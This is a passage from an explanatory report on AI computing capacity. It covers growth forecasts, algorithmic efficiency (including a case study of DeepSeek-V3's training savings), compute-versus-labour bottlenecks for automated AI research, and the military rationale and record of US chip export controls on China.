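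share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years. The last column of the table shows what this leaves for everyone else.

| After | Share of the two companies | Growth of all others in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 27% | 2.7× |
| 2 years | 36% | 2.6× |
| 3 years | 47% | 2.4× |
| 4 years | 63% | 2.1× |
| 5 years | 84% | 1.3× |

For the first three years, other users would hardly notice, because their capacity would still more than double each year. After that, the capacity left for them would quickly become scarce. If the five largest developers started with a combined share of 45% and all grew this fast, they would use up the world's supply in less than three years.

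The assumed growth rates are close to recent ones. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's total capacity roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But two years are too few to establish a trend, and other users may not give up their chips so easily. Google and Meta earn large profits from systems that need the same chips as their AI laboratories.

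Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the total computing supply, they can grow only as fast as that supply. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, the industry would have to triple its spending annually to keep quadrupling its computing. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029, or close to a tenth of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

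The binding input differs between a single company and all companies together. A single company can spend more to get more chips this year, even when factories are running at full capacity, but if all companies spend more, they mostly raise prices until new factories open.

### Growth to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report* of early 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, judged that limits on chip production were significant but unlikely to stop growth at current rates before 2030. This is more plausible for the largest developers than for the world as a whole, because they can take chips from others for several years. They can also move chips from other work to training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this shift alone could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if a developer's total capacity grew more slowly.

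For the world total, the IEA's forecast implies a clear slowdown. The agency expects the electricity use of AI data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. Epoch AI puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at about 40% a year. Together these give:

3 × 1.4^5 ≈ 16 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2025

If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, as newly added capacity has recently, it would reach about 98 times its 2025 level in five years. With efficiency improving by about 40% a year, that would take 18 times as much electricity as in 2025. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, so they would need around 540 GW, more than the average electricity use of the United States.

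The IEA may be too cautious, and chips may improve faster than 40% a year as number formats get shorter. But even if the forecast is off by a factor of three, growth would still be well below its recent pace. Power would not necessarily be the cause of that slowdown, because the forecast already allows for shortages of memory and packaging.

The Bank of America forecast implies a milder slowdown. Growth from $1 trillion to $2.1 trillion in two years means spending rises about 45% a year. With each dollar buying 30–49% more computing every year, the capacity added annually would grow 1.9- to 2.2-fold each year. Spending could thus keep growth fairly close to its recent rate until 2028, if there are enough chips and power to buy.

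Epoch AI's argument that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times also points to slower growth. Investors want to see what one generation of data centres earns before they pay for the next, and each generation takes longer to build. Growth could slow less if investors find a quicker way to judge returns, such as better tests of what new models can do, or if developers build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. Epoch AI allows that a tenfold increase might add as little as four months.

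OpenAI's spending growth has not slowed so far. Its spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the argument, and the company planned to triple it in 2026. This doesn't refute the argument, because renting more of the world's existing capacity takes far less time than building power stations and chip factories. Longer lead times should matter more as the leading developers run out of capacity to take from others.

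Computing capacity would still grow considerably if spending stopped rising. Suppose the world's capacity has just tripled in a year, from 33 units to 100, and spending then stays flat. The same money buys 30% more computing each year, so the industry adds 87 units the next year and 113 the year after. Ignoring chips that wear out, total capacity grows 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second.

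## Can better algorithms take the place of chips?

A developer who can't get more chips can try to reach the same result with less arithmetic. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures progress of this kind as the fall in the compute needed for a fixed result, such as a given test score. If a new training method reaches the old score with a third of the FLOP, each chip does as much for the developer as three did before. Multiplying the two factors gives *effective compute*:

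effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

By some estimates, algorithmic efficiency has grown faster than the supply of chips. An older Epoch AI estimate put algorithmic improvement at about threefold a year, while newly added computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. But part of the measured efficiency gain may depend on having more chips.

### How fast does training get cheaper?

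Researchers usually estimate efficiency gains from models already released. They can pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. Or they can fit a statistical model to compute, dates and test scores, and attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better software, including better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects such estimates, mostly for the main stage of training. The central estimates of the efficiency gain range from 3 to 20 times a year, with error bars from about 1.1 to 300. For all stages of training together, it gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

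The ranges are this wide because few companies publish their training compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A trend line through those two models implies that efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year.

### Why does running a model get cheaper?

The price of running finished models has also fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about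 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because early buyers pay a premium that competition then removes.

The 13-fold figure therefore combines better software with cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects between April 2024 and November 2025, when the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They looked at open-weight models, which any provider can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to algorithms. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, as Epoch AI has estimated, competition accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.5 a year.

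The threefold figure still includes *distillation*, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Such comparisons normally leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but somebody has to train the larger model first. Epoch AI suggests that distillation may have helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months.

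### What did DeepSeek save?

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. DeepSeek (2024) reported that V3 beat other open models and performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower links between chips.

Most of the saving in arithmetic came from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3 405B. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.7×10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of what Meta used. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in FP8.

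A mixture of experts wastes chips if some experts get too many tokens and others too few. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the model uses. After each step, the training program lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

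V3 saves memory with DeepSeek's compressed KV cache, which takes 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3 405B. A context of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 9 GB instead of 66 GB.

The H800's links to other chips in the same server carry 400 GB/s, counting both directions, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. DeepSeek cut memory use enough to train without tensor parallelism, the technique that depends most on those links. It also wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which lets the chips exchange data for one piece of the batch while they compute on another.

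Dividing the total FLOP by the chip-hours gives about 390 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, close to what Meta got from H100s with full-speed links. The comparison favors DeepSeek, because these chips' peak speed is twice as high in FP8 as in 16-bit. Still, slow links evidently didn't leave the H800s idle for most of the run.

### What did the $5.6 million leave out?

DeepSeek put V3's training cost at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. The company said this excluded earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out the cost of training the R1-series model from which some of V3's reasoning ability came. Buying the 2,048 chips would have cost about $53 million at the 2025 price of an H100, far more than renting them for two months. The published figure is a fair estimate of what one more run would cost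 a company that already had the method and could rent the chips.

NVIDIA's shares fell sharply after R1 appeared, as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. But DeepSeek's rivals then bought more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. DeepSeek doesn't publish its chip purchases, so it's harder to tell whether it also bought more.

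Rivals had good reason to keep buying chips, because the same methods work on a larger cluster. If everyone adopts a method that triples efficiency, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute. A developer with less compute also has to catch up with training runs that keep growing. GPT-6 Astra used about 150 times as much training compute as the main phase of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a run of the smaller size could match Astra in about 2.2 years. By then, the largest runs would have grown 33-fold at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

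### Does cheaper AI reduce total use?

Total demand for computing depends on two factors:

total compute = number of tasks × compute per task

If the compute per task falls by two thirds but people run five times as many tasks, total compute use rises by two thirds. Economists use the term *rebound* for the extra use that follows a saving. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, and the case where rebound outweighs the saving is now called the Jevons paradox.

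In AI, even compute per task has often risen, because users move to models that reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, although the price of achieving any given score fell. On a test of PhD-level science, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the price constant.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds the same divergence in market prices. Adjusted for quality, posted prices roughly halved in a year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's index falls much more slowly than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold decline because it covers 3,208 models, while they follow only the cheapest model that reaches each score. The index is also fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may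 have leaked into training data changes the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the measured decline.

These trends don't prove that efficiency caused the growth in demand, because better models would have attracted users even at constant prices. GPU rental prices still rose in early 2026, so savings from better software were not enough to relieve the shortage.

### Which savings appear only at large scale?

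Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where past gains came from. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a small modern model, swapped out one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements since the LSTM, the main language-model design before 2017, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

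They then trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute of notable 2023 models, about 10^22 FLOP, the gains were:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
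| All other changes counted | 2.6× |
| Combined | about 3,360× |

The gains in the first two rows depend on how much compute is used, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a million times less compute, the combined gain might be only 20-fold. A small developer would have gained far less from the same inventions.

The result also makes any single rate of progress hard to interpret, because it depends on the baseline. Transformers with a mixture of experts seem to gain about 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs, simply because developers train them with more compute, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a constant factor of two.

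The main weakness is that the estimate extrapolates the trend across about five orders of magnitude, because, as Epoch AI points out, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning, which have driven much of the recent progress.

If the pattern holds, a shortage of chips slows algorithmic progress too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version:

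capability = the lesser of A and T, multiplied by T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the developer gets more compute. The same paper offers another reading of the evidence, that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different methods.

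### How far can compute replace data?

Developers can partly make up for a shortage of training data with compute. They use models to filter web pages, write new training text and generate practice attempts at tasks. They also buy data, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

Some of what looks like better algorithms may be better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 with changes in training data over a similar period. On a simple reading of the result, which the essay itself calls naive, data engineering accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Gundlach and colleagues put the contribution of data at no more than threefold, but they took that figure from other studies and ran no experiments on it.

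Better data could raise efficiency without more training compute, which would weaken the argument from scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow AI-driven progress but not stop it from accelerating.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Finding better methods takes compute as well as people. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but not at large scale. A method that helps only in large runs may also look useless in a small test. Researchers might still need fewer experiments if they design them better.

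Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this trade-off. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which shows how strongly a laboratory shifts from staff to compute when wages rise relative to the price of compute. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. With equal weights, their formula for research effort is:

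effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as much research labour but no more compute. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58, research effort rises about 35-fold. If σ is 0.5, research effort roughly doubles, and even unlimited labour could not raise it beyond that.

Whitfill and Wu's basic version gave a σ of 2.58. A second version counted the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run instead of its raw compute, and gave −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

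The two versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of a FLOP, which fell steeply relative to wages while laboratories used much more compute per employee. That looks like substitution of compute for labour. The other uses the cost of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so fast. Laboratories still shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments.

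Neither estimate is reliable. The researchers had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is what the second version is meant to study. The basic version uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the analysis should not have changed the answer.

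### Could AI find savings faster than factories can make chips?

A new chip factory takes years to build, but a developer can use a better algorithm as soon as someone finds it. If AI systems could do the research, each improvement would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could find the next improvement sooner. Whether progress speeds up depends on a number usually called r, defined so that doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is below 1, progress slows. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

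Forecasts based on r can miss the compute bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, acknowledges that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress but leaves this constraint out of its model. Past efficiency gains also came while training compute was growing quickly, so they may overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

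Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this last error is probably small. He expects companies to compare this year's methods with last year's, rather than with those of 2012, so only one year of compute growth inflates the result. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3×10^25 in 2026. The old methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. Testing the new methods at the old scale would show a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson's point about measurement is sound, but the size of the correction is a guess until companies publish such tests.

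Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve has already cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that is about three days of ordinary progress. More recent models are far more capable, but when Epoch AI tested six of them on its own work tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for employees. Epoch AI is a research institute rather than a lab that trains frontier models, so its tasks are only indirect evidence about automated AI research.

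Even a fully automated laboratory would have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. A laboratory with more chips could run more researchers. Epoch AI's essay predicts that compute will be a strong bottleneck, but it still gives about a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

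## Why do governments treat chips as a chokepoint for military AI?

If better algorithms can only partly replace chips, a government can slow another country's AI by cutting off its supply of chips. The United States has tried to do this to China since 2022, mainly on military grounds. Whether this policy makes sense depends on how much computing armed forces need, and on whether chips are easier to withhold than the other things AI requires.

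### What do armed forces compute?

Nuclear weapons laboratories run some of the largest supercomputers. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, and in 1995 it started a programme to check its ageing warheads without them. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, now does much of this work by simulating the weapons' performance and safety, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* (2024). In Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025), the laboratory's head of weapon simulation, Rob Neely, says the extra speed lets scientists include manufacturing flaws and hostile environments in their simulations. The laboratory also plans to use El Capitan for two new warheads and for AI assistants trained on classified data (Lawrence Livermore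 National Laboratory, 2024).

These simulations can use almost any amount of computing power. Halving the width of each cell in a three-dimensional grid creates eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long. The work then grows 16-fold, so a machine 16 times as fast only doubles the level of detail.

Most other military computing needs less. The sizes in the table are rough estimates based on the kind of work involved.

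| Use | What the computer does | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | simulates explosions and ageing in 64-bit arithmetic | large supercomputer |
| Aerodynamics | simulates air flow and heating | large cluster for a whole missile or aircraft, a few data-centre chips for one part |
| Codebreaking | tries keys and passwords, looks for patterns | a few data-centre chips for weak passwords, large cluster for short keys |
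| Intelligence analysis | sorts images, recordings and messages | a few data-centre chips to a large cluster, depending on volume |
| Planning and logistics | compares routes, supplies and plans | a few data-centre chips |
| Cyber operations | finds software flaws and writes attack code | a few data-centre chips for one team, large cluster for thousands of AI agents |
| Autonomous vehicles and weapons | recognises objects and steers | small chip on board, plus data-centre chips for training |

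More chips help codebreakers only against weak protection. An eight-character password has about 6.6×10^15 possibilities, and a chip that tried 100 billion a second would get through them all in 18 hours. A 128-bit key has 3.4×10^38 possible values. A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would take about 5 trillion years on average to find the right one, so codebreakers have to find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key.

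A drone needs very little computing in flight. Suppose its vision program does 20 billion operations on each image and handles 30 images a second. That is 0.6 trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of an H100's 16-bit peak.

### Why control chips and not data or people?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument for chips as a point of control. Leading models take thousands of specialised chips, usually in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Outsiders can detect such a site, and they can estimate its capability because chips can be counted and have known speeds.

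Governments can restrict chips more easily than data, algorithms or skilled people. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people can't use the same computing power at once. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, for example by downloading a paper. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA. Skilled people are hard to count or compare, and democracies can't freely restrict where they work or what they think about.

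Finally, governments treat these chips as a chokepoint because so few companies can make them. The EUV machines that TSMC depends on took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access can't quickly turn to another supplier.

Sastry and colleagues rate each input on these four properties. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

| | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to measure | Few suppliers |
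|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | high | high | high | high |
| Data | low | medium | medium | low |
| Algorithms | low | low | medium | medium |
| Skilled people | medium | medium | low | medium |
| Finished model | low | medium | low | high |

Chips also go out of date, which makes stockpiling less useful. One Rubin chip from 2026 can do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 13 A100s from 2020. A buyer cut off in 2020 would still have its A100s but would fall further behind each year.

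The last row of the table is a weak point. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster, but running one copy takes far fewer chips, and a thief can copy the finished model. Rivals can also copy much of its ability through distillation. Chip controls can't stop either kind of copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities taken from American models. The report has an annex on the Chinese AI developer Zhipu and the People's Liberation Army's cyber force.

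### Why can't civilian and military supply be kept apart?

An H200 that recommends videos can also fine-tune a model for hacking, and the seller can't tell from the chip how it will be used. Armed forces also buy from the same suppliers as everyone else. El Capitan, a supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, uses AMD processors from the company's commercial range. In June 2026, Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory that runs El Capitan, put another cluster for nuclear weapons simulation, Lynx, into production. Lynx is part of the Commodity Technology Systems programme, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawrence Livermore deploys Lynx supercomputer for stockpile stewardship* (2026).

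The US Defense Department gets AI models that civilian customers and investors have mostly paid for. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or at most $800 million in total. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A country without a large civilian AI industry would have to pay for the whole training run itself.

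Under a policy called military-civil fusion, China's government tries to remove barriers between civilian research, private companies and the defence industry. US officials concluded that this had weakened their older export controls, many of which applied only when an exporter knew that its goods would go to a forbidden use.

### From Tianhe-2 to the rule of October 2022

The first major licence refusal concerned Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou that was then the fastest in the world. In August 2014 the US government told Intel that it needed a licence to ship more processors for the machine. Intel applied and the government turned it down, according to Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades*. China Economic Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects* reports that an Intel spokesman dated the refusal to late autumn.

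In February 2015 the Commerce Department added the National University of Defense Technology, which built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, and three supercomputing centres to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send US-controlled goods to organisations on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) states that Tianhe-2 and an older machine "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The bureau's official policy was to judge each application on its merits, but one of its senior officials told CNN (2015) that an application to supply the machines "would almost certainly mean a denial".

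The public could not check the accusation because the department wouldn't say how it had reached its conclusion. Tianhe-2's designers said that scientists used it for work such as genome research. Both claims could be true, since many users share a supercomputer. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Government Restricting Supercomputer Chip Exports To China* argued that China could probably find another way to get Tianhe-2's chips, which were ordinary Intel server chips. Tianhe-2 already had 32,000 of them, and Intel could still sell the same chips elsewhere in the country.

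In 2019 the United States extended its restrictions to the companies and institutes developing China's next generation of supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) rested on firmer evidence than the earlier restrictions. Sugon, a computer maker, had publicly acknowledged military customers, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, also newly listed, was owned by a PLA research institute. Winston & Strawn, a law firm, told clients that such machines were linked to nuclear weapons and encryption. The United States added seven more organisations to the list in 2021, including the chip designer Phytium.

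Each listing named particular buyers, who could look for chips through other companies. The rule of 7 October 2022 instead covered all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave these military grounds:

- China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate.
- Autonomous systems used it for radar, jamming, electronic warfare and signals intelligence.
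- Weapons designers used it for nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and the analysis of battlefield effects.

The bureau also cited the surveillance of citizens. It asserted in the rule that these uses were happening but gave no evidence for most of them, although it cited its earlier listings and a US intelligence estimate that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within ten years.

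Exporters now needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China, and the bureau would normally refuse. The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, and help from US citizens and companies to Chinese factories that make them. It covered foreign-made chips as well if their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment, so a US agency can stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer.

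A separate provision of the rule covered parts for supercomputers, which it defined as systems with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about 1,180 cubic metres, or a room of 400 square metres with a 3-metre ceiling. The volume limit keeps many ordinary servers in scattered buildings from counting as one machine. About 1,500 H100s or 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. The bureau expected only five extra licence applications a year under this provision, compared with 1,600 under the chip controls.

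The rule also tightened restrictions on 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, which has since built LineShine.

### What does the dependence on Taiwan put at risk?

Akimitsu traces the idea behind such controls to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a state can turn another country's dependence on its trade into political power. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) likewise suggests that controlling chip bottlenecks may give a state power that doesn't come directly from military superiority.

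But the United States doesn't own the most important bottleneck. TSMC makes nearly all of its most advanced wafers in Taiwan, which China claims. A report quoted by the Taipei Times (2026) warned that a conflict over Taiwan could disrupt global supply chains and US access to critical semiconductors.

Given TSMC's production times, AI chip deliveries would stop within about two months if its wafer and packaging factories both shut down, or within about four if only the wafer factories did. Installed chips would keep working, but the world's AI computing capacity would almost stop growing. That capacity roughly tripled in 2025, so a shutdown at the start of the year would have left the world with little more than a third of the capacity it actually had by the end.

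The controls might make such a conflict slightly more likely, because a country that can't buy TSMC's best chips has less to lose if the factories are destroyed. This effect is probably small, since China's economy uses many other Taiwanese chips. The report in the Taipei Times lists other influences on Beijing's decision, such as the PLA's readiness, Taiwanese politics and whether the United States would intervene.

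China has chokepoints of its own. Akimitsu gives gallium production, which China dominates, a concentration score of about 9,800 out of 10,000. Gallium is used in radar and other military electronics, and China banned its export to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025. Gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so other countries could eventually build their own refineries. China can likewise try to build its own chip factories, though that is much harder. When either side uses a chokepoint, it gives the other a reason to invest in its own production.

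### What have Chinese military buyers obtained?

US officials still argue for chip controls on military grounds. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) concludes that China is trying to get around export controls to obtain chips for "intelligentised warfare", the PLA's term for using AI in weapons, command and logistics. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports the commission's view that Chinese chips, including Huawei's, still trail NVIDIA's and AMD's.

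The commission's evidence includes procurement records from 2019 to 2025. PLA-related organisations repeatedly sought A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. These requests don't prove that the chips arrived or that no Chinese chip would have been good enough. The commission counts NVIDIA's software among the bottlenecks China hasn't overcome, and a laboratory whose programs depend on that software may request NVIDIA chips to avoid rewriting its code.

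Reuters found completed contracts in 2026. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes purchases by Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the Entity List since 2001.

| Buyer within the university | What it obtained | Price |
|---|---|---|
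| Management school, October | two H200s | 874,700 yuan |
| Cybersecurity school, January | two seven-month rentals of servers with eight H200s each | 441,700 and 441,000 yuan |
| Another institute, April | computing on at least 24 A100s, for structures and fluid dynamics | 375,000 yuan |

The management school paid about $66,000 per chip, roughly two and a half times the 2025 price of an H100. Some of the difference is because an H200 costs more, but a buyer on the blacklist probably also paid a premium. The rentals look much cheaper. If each contract was for one server running around the clock, the cybersecurity school paid about $1.65 per chip-hour, less than the $2 that DeepSeek assumed in estimating the cost of its V3 model. At that price, restricted chips can't have been very scarce for a small customer in China.

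The quantities of chips are tiny. At 400 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, eight H200s would do about 6×10^22 FLOP in seven months. That is plenty for adapting an existing model, which was the purpose of the contracts, but only about 1/16,000 of the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. The 24 A100s together have about 1/200 of the 2022 rule's speed threshold for a supercomputer.

Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found several other buyers with close links to the defence industry or military research. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports another case, at a centre also among the 28 organisations in the 2022 rule. These records show that listed institutions can get small numbers of restricted chips, but they are a poor guide to how many the PLA has or wants. The PLA is unlikely to advertise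 its most secret projects, and some recorded purchases, such as a management school's two chips, may have no military use.

### Does the PLA need enough chips for controls to matter?

Smuggled chips or old stock could cover many of the uses in the first table. Reuters found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects that use restricted NVIDIA chips. A commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), estimates that Chinese companies and the military have $10 billion worth of restricted chips. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has testified that the company broke no trade laws. If weapons laboratories received 1% of that $10 billion in H200s, at $66,000 each, they would have about 1,500 chips, just enough for a supercomputer under the 2022 rule.

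China can also use its own chips. LineShine has 27 times the 64-bit speed in that definition and apparently contains no American processors. Whether or not anyone uses it for weapons, China can evidently build machines large enough for the work that led to the 2014 refusal.

Many weapons need no advanced chips. The United States designed the warheads it has today before testing ended in 1992. The fastest computer on the first TOP500 list, published a year later, was at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and did about 60 billion FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of the 64-bit peak of one H100. Engineers often prefer older chips for missiles and satellites, because those chips have a long record of reliability and the weapons stay in service for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security has pointed out that one of the newest transistor designs is faster and also withstands radiation, which is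 a reason to want new chips, but armed forces have managed without them for a long time. Sastry and colleagues concede that specialised military AI may need so little computing that it requires other kinds of control.

Supporters of the controls can answer that these examples come from the past. If the most useful military AI turns out to be a general model that can plan, write software and read intelligence in any language, its quality will depend on the largest training runs a country can manage. Using it widely would also take many chips. For example, an intelligence agency that had a 70-billion-parameter model read 100 million 500-token messages a day would need 7×10^21 FLOP a day, or about 200 H100s at 400 trillion useful FLOP/s each.

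Agents that work on long tasks need far more chips, mainly because their contexts take up so much memory. An eight-chip H100 server running such a model can hold 13 contexts of 128,000 tokens. A cyber force with 10,000 agents using that much context each would need about 770 servers, or more than 6,000 chips. The 16 H200s that the Xi'an cybersecurity school rented would hold about 50 agents.

Even 6,000 chips are a small part of a large country's supply, and a government can give its military priority. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents and its military needs 10,000. If export controls halve the total, the military can still get its 10,000, and civilian users bear the whole loss. The controls then hurt the military indirectly, because the country's AI developers have fewer chips to train the models that the military will later use.

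The chip shortage matters less to the PLA if the models available to it are still good. The House Homeland Security Committee describes Chinese open models as performing near the frontier, which suggests that the shortage has not left the PLA with poor ones. The controls would affect the PLA more directly if it needed hundreds of thousands of chips to run agents, because it would then compete with the rest of the economy for a large share of China's supply.

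## Have export controls on chips held China back?

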